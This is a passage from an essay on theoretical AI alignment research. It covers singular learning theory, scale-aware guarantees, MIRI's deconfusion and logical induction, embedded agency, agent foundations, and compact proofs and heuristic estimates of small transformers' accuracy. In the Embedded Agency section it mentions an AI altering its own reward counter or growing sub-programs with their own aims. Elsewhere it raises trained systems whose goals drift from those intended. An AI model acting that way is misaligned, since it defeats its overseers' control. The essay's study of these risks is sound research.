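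Vaintrob's other case concerns splitting one of a network's weight matrices into two smaller factors. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions. The theory makes a useful prediction if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, the *i*th largest value is often roughly proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the thousandth value is still 6 per cent of the first, and the next is only 0.04 per cent smaller, so there is no natural cutoff below which to round values down to zero. Vaintrob says that predictions based on such a cutoff fail badly, though he left much of the mathematics out of his post.

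### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Joar Skalse had criticized the theory on different grounds in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He asked why a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images when it could have fitted the training images in countless ways that would fail on new ones. Some posts about singular learning theory gave the impression that it had answered this question. Their reasoning was that the learner ends up where *λ* is low, a low *λ* seems to mean a simple function, and simple functions tend to be right about new cases.

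Skalse denied that a low *λ* has to mean a simple function. He described a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of *x* is a product of two, and so on up to five for *x*⁴. Both *x*² and *x*⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1). By his reckoning *x*⁴ has the lower *λ*, although most people would guess *x*². He also thought infinite-data limits were uninteresting, because classical learning theory already explains why learners do well with enough data.

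Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has done much to develop the theory for deep learning, replied in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that he wasn't sure which function had the lower *λ* in this machine, but he accepted that somebody could build a machine with the property Skalse wanted. He thought the theory came close to explaining how any model with more parameters than data can do well on new cases, but agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks do so on real data. He also conceded that some of the theory's publicity had misled people.

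Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how a model's parameters encode functions, because *λ* already depends on this. He added that the theory does predict the average error on new data. For a Bayesian learner whose model can represent the truth, the error is about *λ*/*n*, which is 0.0005 if *λ* is 50 and the number of samples, *n*, is 100,000. He thought deep learning researchers wanted to know something else.

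Skalse never disputed the theorems, and he expected the theory to help explain sudden changes during training. The remaining question was whether the infinite limit is informative about real networks, which Murfet called "an empirical question, not something that is settled at the blackboard". Physicists use the same standard, and Vaintrob also appeals to it when he offers counterexamples. A commenter who seems to have been Vaintrob was more optimistic in that discussion, and thought realistic networks had enough data to show approximate singularities.

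Skalse's own explanation was that most settings of a network's parameters encode simple functions. He guessed that standard networks favour functions that small circuits can compute, and suggested that somebody check. In 2026 Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni announced proofs of roughly this kind of result. They claim that even a vastly oversized network, trained in the Bayesian way, needs only a little data to learn a function that a small circuit can compute. They wrote the papers with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and some are so new that other mathematicians have had little time to check them. Vaintrob is a leading advocate of physics-style reasoning, but physicists usually welcome proofs too.

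### Measurements on trained networks

Researchers can't calculate *λ* exactly for a large network, but they can estimate it by making small random changes to the parameters and recording how the loss responds. Carroll describes a 2024 study, with Hoogland, Murfet and others, that examined the loss landscape around small language models as they trained. The models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged in distinct stages, and the researchers could detect these stages from the geometry without prior knowledge of the data or the model. Murfet was pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula works with fairly few samples in a toy network, but he left open whether it works for large language models.

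Vaintrob admires much of this work. He and Nina Panickssery found that the estimated *λ* tracks the complexity of what a network has learned about modular addition, and differs between networks that memorize and those that generalize. But he thinks such experiments measure thermodynamic quantities, like heat capacity, that would be informative even if singularities played no role. In the regimes that interest him, the estimated *λ* doesn't approach the value Watanabe's theory predicts.

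I think this reading of the evidence is right. A useful estimate of *λ* doesn't confirm the formula, just as a thermometer can be useful to someone with the wrong theory of heat. To confirm it, researchers would have to predict a number such as the 527,000 in the example before training a network, and then find the change where they predicted it. Murfet himself says that singular learning theory is not currently a theory of deep learning and may face fundamental obstacles.

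PIRAMID's researchers are focusing more on mean-field theory. *PIRAMID progress and plans* reports a preprint arguing that the theory captures the overall biases of finite-width networks. More broadly, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and 12 co-authors argue in a 2026 paper that there will be a scientific theory of deep learning. The interviewer in Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, which discusses the paper, calls this view a little controversial.

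### Rare failures

Even if these estimates are accurate for typical behaviour, someone who wants theorems can object that an estimate with no error bound can't exclude rare failures. Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The usual bell curve approximation gives a 4 per cent chance of exactly 100 failures, which is almost exactly right. But it puts the chance of 200 or more failures at about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>, and the true chance is about 70,000 times higher. Physicists have better approximations for rare events, but to use them they have to know which event's probability to calculate.

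The free energy formula is just as insensitive to rare events. If two networks differ only in that one gives a dangerous answer to one input in a billion, and each such answer adds 10 to the loss, that network's average loss is higher by 0.00000001. Over 527,000 samples, this raises *nL* by about 0.005, far less than the terms the formula leaves out.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), including Vaintrob, want a procedure for neural networks similar to renormalization in physics. To renormalize a model of a magnet, physicists group neighbouring atoms into blocks, replace each block with a single value, and work out new equations for the blocks. As they repeat this, a few features come to control the large-scale behaviour and the influence of the rest fades. The procedure for networks would take a network's features,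 a safety-relevant measurement and an acceptable error, and return a shorter list of features with a limit on how much the discarded ones can affect the measurement.

Physicists call this property separation of scales. If it held for a network, no change confined to the discarded details, even an improbable one that might otherwise be catastrophic, could alter the chosen measurement by more than a stated amount. This would limit how much dangerous behaviour could hide in those details. Physicists can prove the property for many idealized systems and support it by experiment in others.

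The physicists accept much of the objection, since they promise an error bound. But their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't yet have such a bound for a real network. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous bounds in toy models first. They would ideally like a strict bound, but think a probabilistic one is reasonably achievable. A probabilistic bound could still allow rare failures, as the debate theorem does. The researchers also propose to check the property by disturbing the discarded features to see whether the measurement changes, but random disturbances could miss a rare failure, as random tests do.

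There is also some evidence that networks don't separate scales well, since changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. In a magnet, atoms interact mainly with their neighbours, which helps stop small disturbances from having large effects. Greenspan and colleagues want an equivalent for networks, but "nearby" could mean adjacent words, related facts or similar patterns of activity, and nobody yet knows which would make the bound hold.

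## The case for informal deconfusion

Researchers can't state a limit on how far a small change can spread through a network until they decide what "nearby" means inside it. Nate Soares thinks people in much of AI alignment are likewise trying to solve problems they can't yet describe properly. In *2018 Update*, which he wrote for MIRI with several colleagues, he calls the remedy deconfusion. It means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

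His simplest example is infinity. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

Georg Cantor and later mathematicians cleared this up. Cantor defined two collections as the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. Adding eight items to an endless list doesn't change its size, because you can move every old item eight places along and put the new ones at the front. But infinity minus infinity has no single answer. If you take the whole numbers from 1 upwards and remove everything above 8, eight numbers remain. If you remove the even numbers instead, infinitely many remain, although the two collections you removed are the same size. By twenty, Soares could think clearly about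 this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because he only had to learn existing concepts.

Soares's other examples come from the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects, guided by intuitions that he could express only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Soares says that James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and reduced it to three lines, though Maxwell actually published twenty equations in 1865, which Oliver Heaviside condensed about two decades later. Archimedes did useful work in what we now call calculus nearly two thousand years before anyone turned it into rules that students could follow. Soares argues that both fields started to grow quickly only when people could pass the ideas on accurately.

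### Why concepts would have to come first

Soares expects developers to direct very powerful AI systems at particular tasks, and he thinks current ideas of "optimization" and "aiming" are too vague for this. As evidence, he says that if pressed to explain either word, he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense.

One of Soares's examples is Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Nobody needs to worry that it will take over the world, however fast its computer, partly because it reasons about a chessboard and not about the world. It would be useful to prove that every system with this limitation lacks certain dangers, but it is unclear what "reasoning about the real world" means. It can't mean considering the exact physical universe as one possibility, because ancient people reasoned well without any idea that equations might describe the universe. Perhaps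 the system has to contain a small model of reality, but then somebody would have to explain why a hunter's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard doesn't. Soares can't explain this, and he suspects that these questions are confused.

A mathematician could pick a definition anyway and prove something about it. The proof might be valid but about the wrong thing, like a proof that a network's outputs satisfy a faulty safety checker. This is why Soares wants to clarify the concepts before proving theorems.

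He worries more that engineers can make progress without the concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. It selected for spreading genes, but people pursue other things that used to go along with that, and they now use birth control. Developers who train ever more capable networks could similarly end up with a system whose goals differ from the ones they trained it for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compares this to trying to land on the Moon before anyone has worked out Newton's mechanics or calculus.

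Soares expects deconfusion to give later developers a clear view of the problem, not to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned system. He also thinks researchers have to clear up some confusions before they can start on others, which would make it hard to catch up late by hiring more people.

### How anyone would know that it had worked

For Soares, signs of success include people writing down a theory where they previously had none, newcomers learning it from a book, and serious thinkers no longer making objections that fail on inspection. He recalls that in 1998 conversations about the dangers of AI went in circles, with people saying things like "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could skip those conversations by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He admits that for now people have to judge MIRI's progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with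 only weak support from demonstrations.

These signs can mislead, because people can talk fluently about a subject and still have the wrong concepts. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives the example of physicists in the late 1800s, who were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether. Even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas of special relativity, never gave up the traditional notions of space and time. The commenter meant this as encouragement, since a field that looks stuck may move quickly once somebody finds better concepts. But the example also implies that people in a field may be poor judges of whether they are still confused.

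### A vague question that became a theorem

MIRI's best-known success in turning a vague question into mathematics concerns beliefs about unproved statements. Mathematicians say that the twin primes conjecture is "probably" true, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but you don't know that. Logicians count "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7" as true, because they count any "if" statement as true when its second half is. Probability theory requires you to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of whatever implies it, so you would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

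*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, based on a stock market. Every day a program called the reasoner publishes prices for statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50 per cent. Other programs, called traders, buy or sell shares based on these prices, while a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements.

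A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. "Possible" here covers every way of assigning truth and falsehood that is logically consistent with the statements proved so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if it satisfies one criterion:

> No trader whose strategy a computer can work out efficiently exploits the market.

"Efficiently" means that the computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

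The easiest result to prove from this is that the prices settle down. Suppose the price of some statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at 40 cents, sell it at 60 and repeat. After 1,000 swings it would have made $200 without ever risking more than 40 cents. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must converge.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other consequences, including one about patterns. Suppose that a tenth of the digits in some series from π are 7s, and that the series is so far along that no efficient trader can calculate its digits in time. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader who sold 10,000 shares would collect $1,500 and pay out about $1,000. At 5 cents, a buyer would make about the same profit. So the price has to approach 10 cents, unless the digits have a pattern that an efficient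 program can detect.

A logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own beliefs, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and the shares are worth $1, but if the price is 60 cents, it is false and they are worth nothing. A logical inductor avoids the paradox by setting prices closer and closer to 50 cents. The definition requires a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so no trader can place a large order to buy just below 50 cents and a large order to sell at 50.

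Garrabrant and colleagues note that before this work, it wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers had listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have, some of them as early as 1950. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, lists 12. Logical inductors were designed to satisfy only two of them: a computer can calculate the probabilities, and no efficient betting strategy can exploit them. The other ten follow. Different people had proposed many of the ten for their own reasons, so this is good evidence that the definition captures something real, although it would be stronger if Garrabrant and colleagues hadn't drawn up the list themselves.

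Soares writes that he was excited to have any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier, rather than by any particular theorem in the paper. ARC's heuristic estimators address a similar question, but they are supposed to respond to particular arguments, whereas a logical inductor learns from which bets have paid off. Much like the earlier researchers, ARC has a list of desirable properties but still no estimator that has them all.

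Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, it doesn't make decisions, and its good properties appear only in the long run. A logical inductor's prices could be replaced with nonsense for the first million days and it would still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because a finite period of bad prices can't give any trader unlimited winnings. With a regret bound, you can at least check whether the guarantee is useful after a given number of steps.

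### A map of problems

*Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published at MIRI in 2018, has almost no theorems. It describes how real agents differ from those in textbook theories, such as the slot machine player who stands outside the machine and affects it only by pulling levers. An AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on. This causes four kinds of difficulty:

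- **There is no clear boundary between the agent and its environment.** The system might alter its own reward counter or damage its own computer.
- **The agent is smaller than its environment.** It can't hold a complete description of the world, so the usual guarantees for Bayesian learners don't apply.
- **The agent has to reason about itself.** For example, it may need to decide whether to trust an improved version of itself.
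- **Its parts may work at cross purposes.** A search for good plans might produce a sub-program that has aims of its own.

In one of the puzzles, an agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent knows its own program and decides by looking for proofs of what it would get from each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, so it takes the $5. Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first half is false, so it is true that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing. The absurd proof was therefore sound, and Löb's theorem implies that some agents of this type will find such a proof.

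The puzzle is useful even without a solution, because anyone who understands it will know not to define an action's outcome with an ordinary "if" statement. That lesson counts as a result under Soares's standard but not under Kosoy's.

Later work developed ideas from *Embedded Agency*. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* names Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism as its two most interesting public projects that year. A Cartesian frame is like a table. The rows are things the agent might do, the columns are ways the rest of the world might be, and each cell contains the situation that results. People can draw several such tables for the same scenario, so the boundary between agent and environment depends on how they divide it up. Garrabrant used these frames to define a "subagent", an idea from *Embedded Agency*. MIRI thought infra-Bayesianism was applicable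 to embedded agency, among many other problems. Demski and Garrabrant also expanded *Embedded Agency* itself.

The follow-up to *Logical Induction* in the same account is less mathematical. Demski chose his essay "Radical Probabilism", which he said could be seen as merely an explanation of the older result, although he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective. His later research agenda tried to make that shift clearer. So in 2020, at least, researchers were developing new formalism from the map and new informal explanations from the theorems. This fits Soares's view that theorems and concepts support each other, but it makes it hard to say when either piece of work was finished.

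### What happened to the 2018 research directions

Most of Soares's 2018 post was about newer work, which MIRI had started in 2017 and largely kept private. Its researchers wanted new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to the methods that train neural networks. They meant to design these foundations from the start so that people could understand and align the resulting systems. They also planned to write software to test their intuitions. Soares reported that the work kept opening exciting lines of inquiry and that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

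Two years later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because they thought powerful AI might arrive before the work was ready. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than expected.

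MIRI did not try to expand its agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022, and the team stayed the same size. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. By December, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one MIRI employee gave a more favourable personal opinion of the older work, calling the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" at the time because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee also said that an ambitious research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. They dated this push to 2020 and 2021, so it may not be the project that Soares described.

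The project's failure is evidence that researchers can have trouble judging their own progress. In 2018 Soares cited exciting new lines of inquiry as a reason for confidence, but they turned out to be a poor indicator of success. Afterwards he could not tell which part of the project had gone wrong, whereas someone can usually find the faulty step in a failed proof. The failure does not refute his claim that alignment needs clearer concepts, because a project can fail even if the problem it addresses is important, and this one relied more on software than the earlier work did.

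The commenter who wrote about the ether would object that MIRI gave up too easily. That commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Conceptual breakthroughs can also look odd from outside until they suddenly make sense to everybody, as Newton's, Darwin's and Einstein's did. This may be true, but a researcher who accepts it has no obvious way to decide when to stop.

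### Altair's defence of working without experiments

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) gives a more recent account of this kind of research. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to formulate and prove theorems. His work therefore differs from that of scientists, who look for a theory that explains what they observe, and from that of mathematicians, who derive theorems from axioms that needn't describe anything real. He assumes that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, but he is "not totally sure" which mathematical objects describe it.

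People sometimes ask agent foundations researchers which experiments they plan to run. Altair says this feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. The powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test, and he thinks present AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks he has enough data. In chemistry, everyday observations fit many possible theories of matter, so people had to do experiments. With AI systems, he argues, we already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out their consequences.

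Altair's main comparison is with Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing defined a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and argued that it could carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Altair doubts that experiments played any part in this. He says Turing had plenty of experience with computers, as agent foundations researchers have with agents, and wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers.

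Two commenters questioned the history. One thought Turing's practical work on computers came after his theory. The other recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve a pure mathematics problem posed by David Hilbert. Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any statement of logic is valid. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version of the history.

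The comparison still holds after this correction, though it changes. Turing had to define a mechanical procedure exactly before he could prove that no such procedure exists. But he started with a precise question, so he knew what the definition had to do. He also had an unusually good check on it, because Alonzo Church had independently proposed a very different-looking definition, and the two turned out to cover exactly the same calculations. Altair is still looking for the right definitions, and agreement of this kind would be strong evidence that he had found them.

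In a dialogue about how new fields form, Altair and Elizabeth consider whether agent foundations could have a paradigm like a science does. Altair suggests that a paradigm might just be a set of methods that people generally agree are successful at solving problems. By that test, deconfusion would succeed once other people used its concepts to solve their own problems.

### The objections to Altair

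Much of an anonymous commenter's reply to Altair's post is about hindsight. The commenter argues that we remember Turing and Einstein because their ideas worked, and forget the many elegant theories that never applied to anything. Computation may be unusual in having a neat definition at all, the commenter adds. The commenter thinks that for every simplified model that captures a complex system, a million similar-looking ones do not, and that only evidence shows which kind you have.

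Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too. Thought experiments and mathematics gave us much of relativity, information theory and the theory of computation, and a few successes of that size may justify many failures. The critic replied that people trusted most of these theories only after experiments had tested and refined them.

Altair's other examples seem to support the critic. He mentions cosmologists, who can't experiment on the early universe, and nuclear physicists, who got the first chain reactions mostly right at the first attempt. But cosmologists had detailed observations to explain, and Enrico Fermi's group took measurements on a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite before starting the first reactor in 1942.

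Mateusz Bagiński, who was broadly sympathetic to Altair, thought it an open question whether a theory of agents would resemble computer science or the study of complex systems, where surprising observations often come before theory. He cited Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found this pattern in measurements, and Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived it from how bodies distribute resources.

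The critic also pointed out that researchers can already study two kinds of partly agent-like system, humans and current AI models, and saw little reason to trust a theory of agency that explains neither when it is applied to the first really powerful AI. The critic quoted Soares's prediction that the first such minds will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. People might have to observe a system like that to find out how far it behaves as an agent.

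Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like running machine learning code, not all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years.

When Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which critics accuse of avoiding tests, Altair answered that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that current models don't show the phenomenon. If researchers will eventually be able to use current models to test the theory, they could presumably also use them now to help rule out bad definitions.

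The critic still worried that mathematics has a "siren-like seduction quality", making an argument look rigorous before anyone knows whether the model fits. *Logical Induction* could mislead readers in this way. Someone who reads only that a logical inductor learns every efficiently recognizable pattern might suppose that the theorem describes a capable reasoner, even though the theorem would still hold if the inductor produced nonsense for its first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues say plainly that their algorithm is impractical, but a less careful reader could cite the theorem without that warning.

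Showell had asked for a testable prediction, and Cole Wyeth, another commenter, offered one. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at imitating a standard method from the theory of ideal prediction. The method gives some weight to every sequence of data that a computer program could produce, with more weight for shorter programs. Wyeth reported that the models apparently do imitate it reasonably well, but he called the connection to agent foundations "very loose" and said he was working on a better example.

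## Whether guarantees can be proved about trained neural networks

Altair's critics wanted theorists to test their ideas on existing systems, and researchers have started to do this for one disputed question, whether guarantees can be proved about trained networks. Kosoy looks for theorems about whole classes of learning algorithms. Another approach is to prove something about the weights of one trained network, which are the numbers that training has set. For a small network, researchers can write such a proof and see how much work it takes.

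Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees about trained neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC. They wanted to know whether mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what procedure it follows, leads to shorter proofs.

### A network that picks the largest number

Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They were one-layer transformers, tiny versions of the design behind today's language models. Four numbers give about 16.8 million possible inputs, and this was the longest input for which the researchers could feasibly check every case. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and these answered 99.92 per cent of inputs correctly on average.

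All the networks worked in roughly the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each part of its input gets. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so 50 got about 41 times as much as 47. They then copied the numbers they attended to, in practice the largest.

Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies for such proofs and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

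| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest limits on errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof relies on a property of this type of network. For example, suppose the network answers 50 whenever the input ends in 20 and its other numbers are a mix of 50s and 7s, and also whenever it ends in 20 and the others are a mix of 50s and 31s. Then it must also answer 50 for the input 50, 7, 31, 20. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. It takes about four million times less compute than brute force, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage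 points.

The saving in computation is much larger for longer inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 10<sup>21</sup> times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

The sub-cubic proofs save more work by considering parts of the network separately, which can lose information. Suppose one part adds some number between 0 and 10 to a score and another part subtracts the same number. The score never changes, but a proof that considers the parts separately has to allow for a drop of 10. The averaging trick moves most of the shared quantity into one of the two parts, so that it cancels. This raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with almost no extra computation.

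Tricks like this work only if somebody knows which parts of the network vary together. Gross and colleagues estimated how many free quantities each proof leaves unexplained, and found about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the proofs that need less computation. They never found a way to handle the copying step with little computation. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through an internal representation with only 32 dimensions.

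Even the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs without a guarantee that the network is right, though the average network gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong.

### How small errors compound

In these networks, attention depends on the product of four matrices, or tables of numbers. Gross and colleagues separated the main pattern, in which larger input numbers get more attention, and treated the remainder as error. In one network they examined closely, this error could change the difference in attention between two input numbers by at most 1.85. The attention given to neighbouring numbers differs by about 7 on the same scale, so the error is too small to put them in the wrong order.

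But to find the 1.85 figure, the researchers had to multiply the four error matrices together, which was the slow step they wanted to avoid. A quicker method is to work out how much each matrix can stretch its input. The limits for the four matrices were about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which together limit the error to about 43. A proof that used this figure would have to allow for an error as large as the real difference between two numbers six apart. An even quicker method gave a limit of 2,732, equivalent to the difference between numbers nearly 400 apart, although the inputs only go up to 63.

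These limits are correct, but they allow for a worst case in which each matrix amplifies the largest possible error from the previous one by the maximum amount. Errors in the real network mostly don't line up this way, though Gross and colleagues had no short proof of this.

The limit on the error has a large effect on the guaranteed accuracy. For the same network, a method that multiplies out some of the matrices limited the error to 5.67, and a proof of that type guaranteed 64 per cent accuracy. A version of the method that needs less compute gave a limit of 97, and the guarantee fell to 29 per cent.

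ARC concluded that "provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal". Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across layers, which would support ARC's conclusion. If so, further study of a network wouldn't be enough to produce a short proof.

However, the experiment doesn't establish ARC's conclusion. It measures how much computation is needed for the proofs one team wrote for one simple kind of network, and the averaging trick shows how much a single observation can improve such proofs. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach can scale, and that much depends on whether people can understand large networks at all. Their networks also weren't trained to make proofs easier. Other researchers do train networks for this purpose, though the proofs usually cover only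 small changes to a particular input.

### Modular addition and other follow-up work

The networks that pick the largest number have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the main components of a language model. Each neuron in an MLP adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer like this in small transformers trained on clock arithmetic with 59 hours instead of 12. Earlier researchers had found out what the layer does by trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues found that it works by approximating the area under a curve as a sum of rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle.

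A simplified version shows how this helps with a proof. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so if a rectangle is 0.05 wide and takes its height from the curve at its midpoint, its area is wrong by at most 0.00125. About 126 such rectangles cover the full circle, so we can show without testing any inputs that the total error is at most 0.16. The exact answer has an average size of about 0.42.

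The neurons in a real network are less evenly spaced. Yip and colleagues still obtained what they call a non-vacuous bound, meaning that the error is smaller than the quantity the layer computes. Calculating the bound takes time proportional to the number of weights. This is progress on a component that earlier work treated as a black box. But the bound covers only one layer's output, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

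Wilson Wu and others have applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, such as finding the single shuffle of a pack of cards equivalent to two shuffles in a row. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to score explanations of networks, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues also describe them as a measure of understanding. Scoring explanations is a more modest aim than guaranteeing safety, and small networks are enough to test it.

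A post about using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers suggests proving accuracy only on typical inputs, then proving that most inputs are typical. For example, 100 coin tosses produce fewer than 35 or more than 65 heads only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so a network could learn a method that fails in those cases and still do very well. A proof that left out those cases would be easier to write, but the post acknowledges that it would also leave out the rare inputs a hostile user might look for.

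### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

ARC's alternative is to estimate the errors. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 could each be positive or negative, a proof has to allow for a total as large as 100, while someone who assumes the errors are independent would expect a total with a magnitude of around 1.

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this on a network with the same design. The network picks the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. Wu estimated the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the right answer.

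He represented each uncertain quantity inside the network by ten equally likely values. To combine two quantities, he calculated the result for all 100 pairs of values, sorted the results and averaged them in groups of ten to get ten new values. This treats the two quantities as independent, which is often not quite true. For example, the network's attention weights on its ten inputs have to add up to 1, so a larger weight on one leaves less for the others. The estimate took about three seconds.

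For a thoroughly trained network, Wu estimated an accuracy of 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. The cubic proof of Gross and colleagues guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.4 per cent for their networks that pick the largest of ten numbers. The comparison is rough because the networks and the measures of accuracy differ. A guess of 1 would also have been off by only 0.0001, which makes the closeness of Wu's estimate less impressive.

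In his other, harder test, Wu made 100 damaged copies of the network by adding random noise to its weights. His estimates of their accuracy were too high by about 2.5 percentage points on average, which is still far closer than the proofs came. But the estimates usually overstated accuracy, which a valid proof of a lower bound can't do, and overstating accuracy is the worse error for safety.

Wu also strongly suspected that his argument would fail surprise accounting, ARC's test for a good explanation, because the argument relies on too many details of the network. He hadn't done the full calculation.

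### Cumulant propagation

In May 2026 ARC published a more general method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The method estimates an MLP's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, after the network's weights have been chosen at random and fixed.

Wu and colleagues calculate how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer, instead of sampling. They describe the distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how much neurons vary together. Cumulants of third order and above measure departures from a bell curve.

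The method, called cumulant propagation, works like this:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, *K*. In the experiments, *K* ranged from 1 to 4.
2. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Every input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
3. Work out what the weights do to the cumulants. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, so its average is the weighted sum of their averages. Similar rules cover the higher orders.
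4. Work out what the activation function does. This step replaces the function with a series of polynomials and drops the terms that should be small.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer, then read off the average output.

The difficult part is deciding what to drop in step 4. Suppose the totals in two neurons each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is *ρ*. After ReLU, the covariance of the two neurons is

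> 0.25*ρ* + 0.080*ρ*² + smaller terms.

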